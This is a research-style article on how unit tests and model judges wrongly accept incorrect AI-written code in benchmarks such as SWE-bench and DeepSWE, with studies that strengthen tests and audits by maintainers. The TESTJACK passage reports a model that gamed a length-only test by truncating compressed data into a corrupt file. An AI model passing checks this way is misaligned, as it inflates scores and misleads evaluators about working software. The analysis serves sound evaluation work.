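# False-positive grading by unit tests and model judges in AI capability scores

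## How an automatic grader turns attempts into a pass rate

Developers and outside evaluators measure what an AI model can do mostly by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and counting how many it solves. A grader decides whether each attempt solved the task. The grader can be a suite of tests, a model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. Because a large evaluation produces thousands of attempts, the grader is usually a program or a second language model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and it appears on leaderboards and in model announcements.

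A grader can accept an incorrect attempt, which is called a false positive or wrong pass, or reject a correct one, which is called a false negative or wrong failure. Wrong passes push the score above the model's true success rate, and wrong failures push it below.

### Grading a code change in SWE-bench

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and a project maintainer merges it if it is good enough. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result. They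 then ran the tests with and without the code change, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing.

The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. SWE-bench Verified withholds the reference patch, which is the human-written change that resolved the issue, and two sets of tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass in both cases, so they check that the change has not broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

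Grading then runs as follows:

1. The evaluation program restores the project to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the new and changed tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too the attempt scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the original pull request edited and reads off which tests passed.
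5. It accepts the attempt only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

The official rule gives no partial credit. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) restates it, a patch that fixes half the bug counts the same as an attempt that yields no valid patch.

In one task from the algebra library SymPy, the issue reports that a function called kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so the old code fails and the repaired code passes. But a change that fixed only this input and left similar inputs broken would also pass the test. An attempt must pass every test that is run, but those tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. Step 4 narrows the coverage further because the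 program skips every test file that the original pull request didn't change, so a patch can break a function that one of those files covers and still pass.

### The Verified and Pro versions

Two later versions keep this procedure and change the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately, and the harshest label counted. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. The developers rated whether the issue description was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They had no rating scale for tests that accept bad solutions and could only mention such tests in a free-text field, so the screening mainly removed tasks that could wrongly fail valid solutions.

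*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses harder tasks. It has 1,865 of them from 41 projects: 731 public, 858 held out and 276 from the private code of startups. It excludes trivial edits, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines across about four files. It uses the same two kinds of tests, but the prompt adds a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect, since a valid solution that used other names would otherwise fail. Here too, the additions protect correct work from rejection but do little to strengthen weak tests.

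OpenAI no longer recommends either version. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* cited flawed tests and leakage of the solutions into training data, and recommended Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the pass rate of frontier models on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI named no successor. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks from the company Datacurve. Verified and Pro still matter here because much of what researchers know about grading errors in code comes from them.

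The pass rate is an average of the grader's verdicts. With one attempt per task, it is the share of tasks solved. When models try each task more than once, evaluators usually average over all attempts. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports DeepSWE results as the share of attempts that pass across four runs of the full task set per model. Some newer benchmarks give partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines weighted criteria with pass/fail gates for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change.

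### Model judges

Many answers, such as a proof in prose or a reply to a research question, contain no code for a test suite to run. Evaluators often grade these with a model judge, which is a language model instructed to decide whether an answer is correct.

A judge with a reference answer receives the question, the attempt and a known correct answer, and checks whether the attempt agrees with the correct answer. This is mostly matching, and it suits questions with a short, definite answer that a model may phrase in many ways, such as a number, a name or a formula.

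A judge without a reference answer gets only the question and the attempt, and sometimes a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover. It has to work out on its own whether the attempt is right, so it may fail on the same questions the model under test gets wrong. Such judges also grade code. Faros AI, a software vendor, used one to score patches against a rubric and then compared its scores with the test results.

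### Four outcomes and three rates

Each attempt is either correct or incorrect, and the grader either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct. The grader accepts all 60 and also accepts 10 of the 40 incorrect ones.

| | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 60 (right passes) | 10 (wrong passes) | 70 |
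| Grader rejects | 0 (wrong failures) | 30 (right failures) | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true success rate, written θ, is 60%. The pass rate is 70%, so the score is inflated by 10 percentage points. Three further quantities describe the grader's errors:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts: 60 of 60, or 100%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect attempts that the grader accepts: 10 of 40, or 25%. One minus the FPR is the specificity.
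- The wrong share of passes is the share of accepted attempts that are incorrect: 10 of 70, or about 14%.

People often confuse the FPR with the wrong share of passes because the two have the same numerator, but they can differ widely. Suppose the same grader scores a weaker model that gets only 20 of 100 attempts right. It accepts those 20 and, with an FPR of 25%, also accepts 20 of the 80 incorrect attempts. The pass rate is then 40%, and the wrong share of passes is 50%, even though the grader is no worse than before.

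A benchmark's builders can check for both errors before testing any model. Pigott requires the reference patch to get full marks and the untouched project to get zero, and nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader has to classify correctly. These checks catch gross faults, but they don't give the FPR for a real model, whose mistakes may look nothing like the ones the builders wrote by hand.

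### Published figures count different things

A published "false positive" figure means little unless the reader knows its denominator. In the worked example, the 10 wrong passes are 25% of the incorrect attempts, 14% of the passes and 10% of all attempts, and any of these percentages could appear in a headline as the rate at which the grader accepts wrong work.

For code, the most common figure is the share of passing patches that are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. This is not an FPR, because it excludes patches that failed the original tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports 7.8% for a similar quantity. Its abstract describes this as a share of all patches, but the underlying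 counts include only passing ones. For one of the three coding tools studied, the count was 26 of 311. Those 26 patches account for 5.2 percentage points of that tool's score on the full 500-task benchmark.

In a March 2026 note, METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses "false positive rate" for a figure among patches that had already passed the tests. It plots the share of those patches that project maintainers would merge, which is one minus the share of passes that were wrong. Its "false-negative rate" of 3.7% is also nonstandard, because it is 1 of 27 issues on which the tests had rejected a patch, whereas a false-negative rate is usually a share of correct attempts.

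Other reports don't specify the denominator of their error rates. Datacurve compared the tests of SWE-Bench Pro with the verdicts of a model judge on 30 randomly chosen tasks. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These figures could be shares of the wrong and correct attempts respectively, as most readers will assume, or shares of all attempts. The two readings imply quite different levels of grader accuracy. OpenAI's audit of Pro counts tasks instead. Its human reviewers picked tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its automated review did so in 4.1%. A wrong solution could pass such a task, but these percentages don't measure how many models actually passed that way.

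### Wrong by what standard?

All of these rates presuppose that somebody knows which attempts are correct. In practice "correct" means correct by a reference standard, a stricter judgement that researchers set above the grader. Four are in common use for code:

- more tests, either the project's full suite or newly written ones;
- comparison with the reference patch, to see whether the two changes make the program behave alike;
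- expert review of the patch against the issue;
- willingness to merge, where a maintainer says whether the project would take the change, which brings in style and upkeep as well as function.

The choice of tests greatly affects the result, as Wang and colleagues showed on a single set of passing patches. When they ran all of the developers' tests, and not just the files that SWE-bench uses, 7.8% of the patches turned out to be wrong. They then had a language model write tests that would pass under either the model's patch or the reference patch, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference. Because an issue may allow more than one behaviour, they inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and found 22 certainly incorrect, 4 correct and 51 that they could not settle. Extrapolating from the certain cases, they estimated that about 11%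 of the passing patches were wrong.

A reference standard can leave some cases undecided, as it did with those 51 patches, and it can also be wrong. When two graders disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Datacurve used a model judge as the standard and counted the tests' errors against it. Faros AI started with 152 patches that had failed the tests but that its judge had scored above the average passing patch, and it had to review them one by one to find out whether the tests or the rubric had erred. The true success rate θ also depends on the reference standard. A stricter standard reclassifies some correct passes as incorrect, which lowers θ and raises the measured inflation without any change in the model or its score.

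### Time horizons and capability thresholds

Pass verdicts also feed into measures that are not expressed as pass rates, such as the 50% time horizon. METR fits a curve to a model's passes and failures, plotted against the time each task takes a person. The horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself works.

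A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that a developer or evaluator has said will trigger a safety decision, such as requiring stronger safeguards before a model's release. OpenAI has used SWE-bench in this way under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In 2024 the company described a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and it tracked that level with several evaluations, including SWE-bench.

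## Incorrect programs that pass weak test suites

A test suite accepts an incorrect program when the tests don't check any of the behavior the program gets wrong. Each test tries one or a few inputs, while users may supply any input. Software researchers therefore call a patch that passes its tests "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

SWE-bench is especially prone to accepting incorrect patches because its tests come from pull requests. A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a few tests to confirm that the fix works, and has little reason to test for mistakes that other patches might contain. The benchmark uses those tests to grade patches from dozens of AI systems, each of which makes its own mistakes.

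### Where the gaps are

Researchers who examined wrong passes have found several kinds of gap:

- Some tests try too few inputs. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to cope with missing data. The developers' test deletes x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately, which works in that case but raises an error when only x values are missing, as Yu, Zhu and colleagues showed in *UTBoost* (2025).
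- Part of the new code may never run during testing. Wang and colleagues found a SymPy patch that refers to an error type it never defines. Python reports such a mistake only when it reaches the line, and no test reached it.
- SWE-bench may skip the test file that would have failed. One patch for the web framework Django changed how the software encodes session data. It passed the pull request's tests but failed an older test of the matching decoding function, in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run.
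- A test can cover one function and ignore the code that relies on it. Django's escape function prepares text for display on a web page, and a second function, urlize, reverses that step before it processes web addresses. A change to escape's output therefore required a change to urlize too. An agent called Trae changed only escape and passed, because the tests looked only at escape's own output (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*).
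- A test can run the right code and check too little about the result. In a DeepSWE task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than an earlier one. One model simply cut the compressed data to one byte less than the earlier length, which left a corrupt file. The test compared only the lengths, as Yao, Wang and colleagues report in *TESTJACK* (2026). This was an exploit pass, meaning that the model used a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task.

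### A wrong patch and the input that exposes it

Wang and colleagues analyze a patch that the coding agent CodeStory wrote for SymPy. SymPy's Point2D class represents points in the plane and does not allow imaginary coordinates. Users can set an option called evaluate to False to stop SymPy from simplifying expressions. According to the issue the patch was meant to fix, this setting makes SymPy reject even the ordinary point (1, 2), with an error about imaginary coordinates.

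The bug is in SymPy's coordinate check, which takes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises an error if Python treats the result as true. With evaluate set to False, Python always treats the result as true, even for a real number. The reference patch keeps the check but makes it test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluate is False.

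The reference patch and CodeStory's patch both fix the symptom reported in the issue, so both pass the tests. They behave differently on Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False), where I is the imaginary unit. SymPy correctly raises an error with the reference patch but creates an invalid point with CodeStory's.

Wang and colleagues had to look up how SymPy defines the functions involved to settle which patch was right, because comparing the two patches was not enough. But once someone has found an input like this one, anyone can run it on every later patch for the same issue, whereas a human review has to start again each time.

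### Earlier findings

The problem is older than language models. Wang and colleagues cite two 2015 studies of automatic software repair. In one, researchers examined 84 Java patches that had passed their tests and judged only 11 correct. In the other, most of the passing patches amounted to deleting the faulty feature.

The team behind AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, estimated that 30% to 60% of the solutions that passed the tests in existing datasets were wrong. It cut that share to 4% on its own dataset by generating many more tests. Many solutions that were correct but too slow still passed, because slowness shows up only on large inputs. In 2023, EvalPlus added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, by altering existing inputs, for example by repeating or removing an item in a list. Li and colleagues report that pass rates fell by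 15% to 20%.

SWE-Bench+ (2024) checked one agent's passing SWE-bench patches by hand and cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, as Yao and colleagues recount. Weak tests account for only part of that drop, which also reflects the removal of patches where the solution had leaked to the model. Hand inspection is slow, and later studies mostly generate tests by machine.

### Differential testing against the reference patch

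Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for different results. SWE-bench suits this method because every task comes with a reference patch. Wang and colleagues built a tool for it called PatchDiff, which works in three steps:

1. It runs the existing tests on both versions and records which functions each test calls on the way to the changed code. From these it picks up to ten functions that lie close to the change.
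2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times on each version. It keeps the test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other, which removes most tests that fail at random.

Test generators find many more differences in behaviour when they target the changed code. PatchDiff, which does this, found a difference for 56 of 133 passing patches, while two general-purpose test generators found none.

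On average, 82.7% of the patches that behaved differently from the reference passed all the developers' tests, so running the test files that SWE-bench skips would have caught few of them.

Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, half fixed the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's patch did. Six fixed the issue only for some inputs, three added a needless and harmful change, and two contained plain coding errors. The team estimates that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate scores by 6.2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 6.4 according to its main text.

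That estimate counts only the patches that the team was certain were wrong. If the 51 patches that the team could not settle were also wrong, the share of wrong passes would be about 31%. The data are compatible with any share between these two figures. The tools tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

Yu and colleagues also compared patches with the reference, but they did so to repair the benchmark. Their tool, UTBoost, uses a language model to read the issue and the code, choose where a new test belongs, and write it. When a model's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case to decide whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark.

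They counted 345 wrong patches that the leaderboards had recorded as passes, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Correcting them changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55% to 54.2%. It lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

Some of the 345 wrong patches passed because of errors in reading the test results rather than weak tests. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract results from a text log, and the parser misread many entries. In one case it treated the sentence "Tests altering of the primary key" as the name of a test. More than half of the tasks in each benchmark had errors of this kind. The new tests alone account for 262 of the wrong patches, so the other 83 were found only when Yu and colleagues repaired the parser.

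### Planting errors to find the gaps

In mutation testing, researchers make small deliberate errors in a correct program and run the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If a mutant still passes, its error shows where the tests have a gap. Unlike differential testing of submitted patches, this works before any AI system has attempted the task.

*SWE-ABS* uses mutation in the second of two stages. In the first stage, a language model writes extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then loosens any test that depends on an incidental detail of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines of code affect the change or depend on it, and the model writes tests for the lines that no test has run.

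In the second stage, the model plants subtle errors in the reference patch to create "mutants". One task concerned a file format in which "NO" marks missing data, regardless of case. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the existing tests used only the first two spellings. When a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test to catch it. When a mutant that is equivalent to the reference fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it. Three model votes decide which mutants are equivalent, and these verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a sample of 100.

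In 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the model's first draft of extra tests caught at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The first stage, covering more lines, raised that number to 198, and the second stage, mutation, raised it to 251. A test can run a line and still miss a bug if it doesn't check what the line produces.

The strengthened tests rejected about one in five previously passing patches and changed the rank of all of the top 30 agents. The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The average drop was 14.56 percentage points, and individual drops ranged from 10.6 to 18.4.

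*SWE-ABS* sorts 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML lists 46% as logic errors, 29% as incomplete fixes, 13% as mismatched data types and 12% as failures on boundary cases such as empty inputs. One logic error concerned Django's "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who have permission to add records. The patch also required permission to change existing records, so it hid the button from some users who should have seen it. The categories involve judgement, and the earlier March 2026 preprint put 35% under incomplete fixes and 7% under mismatched data types.

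*SWE-ABS* also covers 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Its new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of them (64.7%), and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. The paper concludes that a harder benchmark does not necessarily have stronger tests. That seems right, but the figures don't show that Pro's tests are weaker than Verified's. The Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks, including any that no agent had passed and that therefore had no passing patches to reject.

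STING, the tool that Li and colleagues built, generates mutants with 32 fixed rules, such as swapping "and" with "or", and with a language model that imitates a slightly mistaken developer. A new test must fail on at least one mutant that passed the old tests. It must also pass on the reference patch and on rewritten versions of the patch that behave the same way.

In 77% of Verified's tasks, at least one mutant passed the original tests. This figure describes the tests and does not measure how often AI systems make those mistakes. The effect on real scores was much smaller. After STING added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, the resolved rates of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

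### Auditing each passing attempt

Tests written in advance catch only the mistakes that a person or model anticipated. TestJack, from Yao and colleagues, instead looks for faults in each individual passing attempt.

An auditing agent running on GPT-5.5 first sets up three copies of the project: one with the model's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. Then it checks the model's patch for suspicious code, such as branches that no test runs or hard-coded answers that match a known test. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the model's patch and pass on the reference. A second agent reviews the test against the task description alone and rejects it if it checks for something the description doesn't require.

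Yao and colleagues ran this audit on 4,487 passing attempts from five benchmarks, and it rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. The overall pass rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected by the audit | Wrong share of passes | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
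| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The SWE-Marathon figure rests on only two tasks. DeepSWE is more surprising because its tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. One of its tasks was to let users of a programming language replace every second or third item of a list, or fill a list backwards. The official tests always took the new values from a separate list. One model's patch failed when a user assigned a list to itself in reverse order, because it overwrote the list while still reading from it.

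The two SWE-bench rows are the fairest to compare because both used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same agent software. The share of its passing solutions that were wrong was almost four times as high on Pro as on Verified. Leaked solutions may explain part of the difference, because a model that reproduces the reference patch from memory will pass any valid test. Pro's tasks are also larger and come with lists of requirements, so a model has more to get wrong and an auditor has more to check.

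### Security patches that only stop the crash

Security benchmarks often use an even narrower test. A vulnerability report usually comes with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash, and the benchmark checks whether the patched program still crashes on it. A patch can pass by blocking only that way of triggering the flaw. Such a patch leaves users worse off in one respect, because they now believe the flaw is fixed.

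*PatchBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The agent passed 97.3% under the original checks. The paper doubts that this shows reliable repair, because the model might have memorised public fixes and a patch might only suppress the crash.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects and graded each patch in four phases. The patched project must build, the proof of concept must not cause the crash in any of ten runs, the project's existing tests must pass, and the tests the developers added with their own fix must pass.

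A bug in the programming language PHP shows why the last phase matters. PHP's range function produces a list of numbers or letters between two endpoints, and it crashed on the input range(9.9, []), where the second endpoint is an empty list. One possible patch stops the crash by raising an error whenever either endpoint is not text. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a text value, so range(9.9, '0') should return a list of numbers, and with this patch it raises an error instead. The patch passes all of PHP's older tests, and only the developers' new test exposes the flaw.

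*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for three generations of Claude models. Patches from the newest, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only about 61%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed the developers' tests.

Some of those failures may not be the model's fault. In one case an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file. Developers' tests can also require behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention. Even so, the PHP example is a real defect in a documented feature, and a benchmark that checks only for crashes would count it as a success.

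### How far to trust the stricter tests

The stricter graders in these studies can also be wrong, since a patch may behave differently from the reference patch without being incorrect. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, users could not save a figure to disk because its canvas attribute could not be stored. CodeStory's patch left the canvas empty after the figure was reloaded, while the reference patch kept it available. The issue doesn't specify which should happen, and Wang and colleagues left the case undecided. Li and colleagues overlook this distinction when they cite the 29.6% of patches that behaved differently as the share that were incorrect, a claim Wang and colleagues never made.

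Generated tests can require incidental details of the reference patch. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the program crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The reference patch fixed this and also happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters. One of the tests generated for *SWE-ABS* required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected correct fixes with a different limit.

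The researchers reviewed all 500 tasks and found faulty generated tests in 53. They corrected these tests before computing the headline figure of 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the figure to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose generated tests had needed correction.

The results for SWE-bench Verified show how much depends on the method:

| Study | Passing patches | Share rejected or judged wrong | Standard |
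|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' tests, rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 1.0% | Generated tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% | Audit of each attempt against the task description |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | 7.8% | Developers' full test suite |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | about 11% | Full suite plus inspection of a sample |
| *SWE-ABS*, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% | Generated tests |
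| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 19.8% | Generated tests, corrected by hand |

The first and last rows cover the same patches, but one set of tests rejected about twenty times as many as the other. A low figure may only mean that the researchers didn't search hard for errors, and a high one may include correct patches that were wrongly rejected. The rows also cover different models, so the gap between 7.6% and 19.8% could reflect better patches as well as a fairer standard.

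TestJack addresses the second problem by judging each test against the task description, but its results are somewhat uncertain. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that audits a few attempts per task and reruns the resulting tests on all the others. This version cost 85% less and found 72.4% of the faults found by the full audit. It also rejected 1,863 attempts, about half of which the full audit had not rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. If so, whether many of these attempts are correct depends on how the task is interpreted, and TestJack uses a language model to interpret it.

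I would therefore put most weight on the cases where a person has confirmed the fault or where the developers' own tests reveal it.

By that standard, the most reliable figures for Verified are the 7.8% from the full test suite and the roughly 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated.

### A benchmark whose tests held up

Not all benchmarks have weak tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of debugging tasks, most of which its researchers made by planting errors in working programs. Experienced Python programmers reviewed 100 patches that had passed the tests, checking each against its task description, and found no errors. With a sample of that size, as many as about 3% of passing patches could still be wrong, and reviewers can miss faults when they only read the code.

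As a second check, the researchers submitted 216 passing patches that differed from the original correct program to LeetCode, a programming-practice site that runs its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of passing patches that were wrong. It also leaves out patches identical to the original program, so the share among all passing patches on those tasks should be lower.

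Better tests are one reason for the result. The short programs come from BigCodeBench, whose tests run 99% of the branches in the code on average, and LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests. Contest organisers write tests to eliminate wrong solutions, and LiveCodeBench's builders added more tests designed to break programs. The larger tasks use the full test suites of real projects, including the older tests that SWE-bench skips.

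The tasks also leave less room for undetected errors. The researchers kept a planted error only if it made the existing tests fail. The model starts from a program that is correct except for a few lines, and a small repair has few chances to break anything else. An earlier check of LiveCodeBench tasks where models write the whole program found that 6.5% of a sample of 101 were incorrect programs that passed the tests.

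The researchers hypothesize that the small size of the repairs may explain this, and they have some evidence. On average, only 25% of the edits in the patches that LeetCode rejected were needed for the repair, compared with 45% in the patches it accepted. The comparison includes only four rejected patches, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding on SWE-bench that 8 of the 22 certainly wrong patches failed because of changes that the reference patch did not make.

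## Code that passes the tests but that human reviewers reject

The studies of weak test suites examined whether a passing patch makes the program do the right thing. Project maintainers also consider whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with its own tests and documentation. They reject many patches that pass the tests, and reports of these rejections often don't distinguish code that does the wrong thing (a failure of functional correctness) from code that works but that the project would not accept (a failure of mergeability).

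A patch that passes the tests but misbehaves is a false positive whether the reader takes the score to mean correct behavior or usable work. If the patch works but needs tidying, it is a false positive only under the second reading. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could make software do should care mostly about function, since untidy code still runs. An employer deciding how much review time to budget should care about both function and tidiness.

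METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes working code that no maintainer would merge. An agent had to add a function to stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The function cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several units stays whole. The agent's version passed the human developer's 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human's. But the agent had reimplemented a counting routine that the library already contained, added redundant checks, and had not provided adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

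The two standards are sometimes hard to separate. In another stdlib task, the agent wrote a function that runs a piece of code on every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, while the human's returned nothing. It also skipped empty slots, which the human's version visited. The issue doesn't specify either behavior, and the tests don't check for them. METR counted the patch as functionally correct.

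### METR's review of 18 tasks

METR took 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 from stdlib and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each issue and a working copy of the project, but not the tests from the maintainer's pull request. METR then ran those tests on the agent's code, which passed 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

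METR then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of the 18 by hand. The reviewers looked for five faults: wrong or missing core functionality, inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, formatting or typing errors, and other quality problems such as code that is hard to maintain. A patch with any of these faults did not count as mergeable. All 15 had at least three, so none was mergeable.

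The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard. For the four patches that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do such tasks from scratch. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its reviewers, who did not maintain either project, made them by comparing each patch with the human-written one.

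The zero may overstate how poorly the agent does. A true merge rate of nearly 20% could produce no successes in 15 tries. The agent's instructions told it to test its work and run the project's style checks but did not mention documentation. METR also chose mature projects with hundreds of contributors and very high standards, and it says agents may do better on the non-functional points in other projects.

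### How much of the gap was functional failure

Four of the 15 reviewed patches from one model passed the tests (27%, compared with the 38% average over all runs given above). METR found a core functional fault in one of those four and in all 11 patches that failed, so three of the 15 patches worked, but none was mergeable.

| | Function as the standard | Mergeability as the standard |
|---|---|---|
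| Pass rate by tests | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| True success rate θ | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Wrong passes | 1 | 4 |
| Inflation of the score | 7 points | 27 points |
| Wrong share of passes | 25% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Functional failures account for about 7 of the 27 points between the test score and the merge rate, and other problems account for the remaining 20. "Style" is a loose name for these other problems. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other quality problems. A missing test is more than a matter of taste, because the next developer to change the function will get no warning if they break it.

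Only four patches passed, so a single verdict changes the split by a quarter of the gap. The table is therefore better evidence of how the two standards differ than of how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes faulty code.

### METR's review with project maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. Together they covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

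The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. Based on METR's counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and were reviewed as a side check. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. It did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the patch. They could accept the patch or request changes, with a main reason for any request. They also rated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

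Some of the rules favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault its earlier review had found in all four passing patches.

### The human baseline

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so a raw rejection rate overstates how bad a set of patches is. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

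METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the average test score was 24.2 percentage points above the average maintainer score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it the gap was 34.9 points. METR shows the underlying rates only in charts, but the two gaps are enough to recover them. Let p be the average pass rate and m the average raw merge rate, both in percent:

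p − m = 34.9

p − m/0.68 = 24.2

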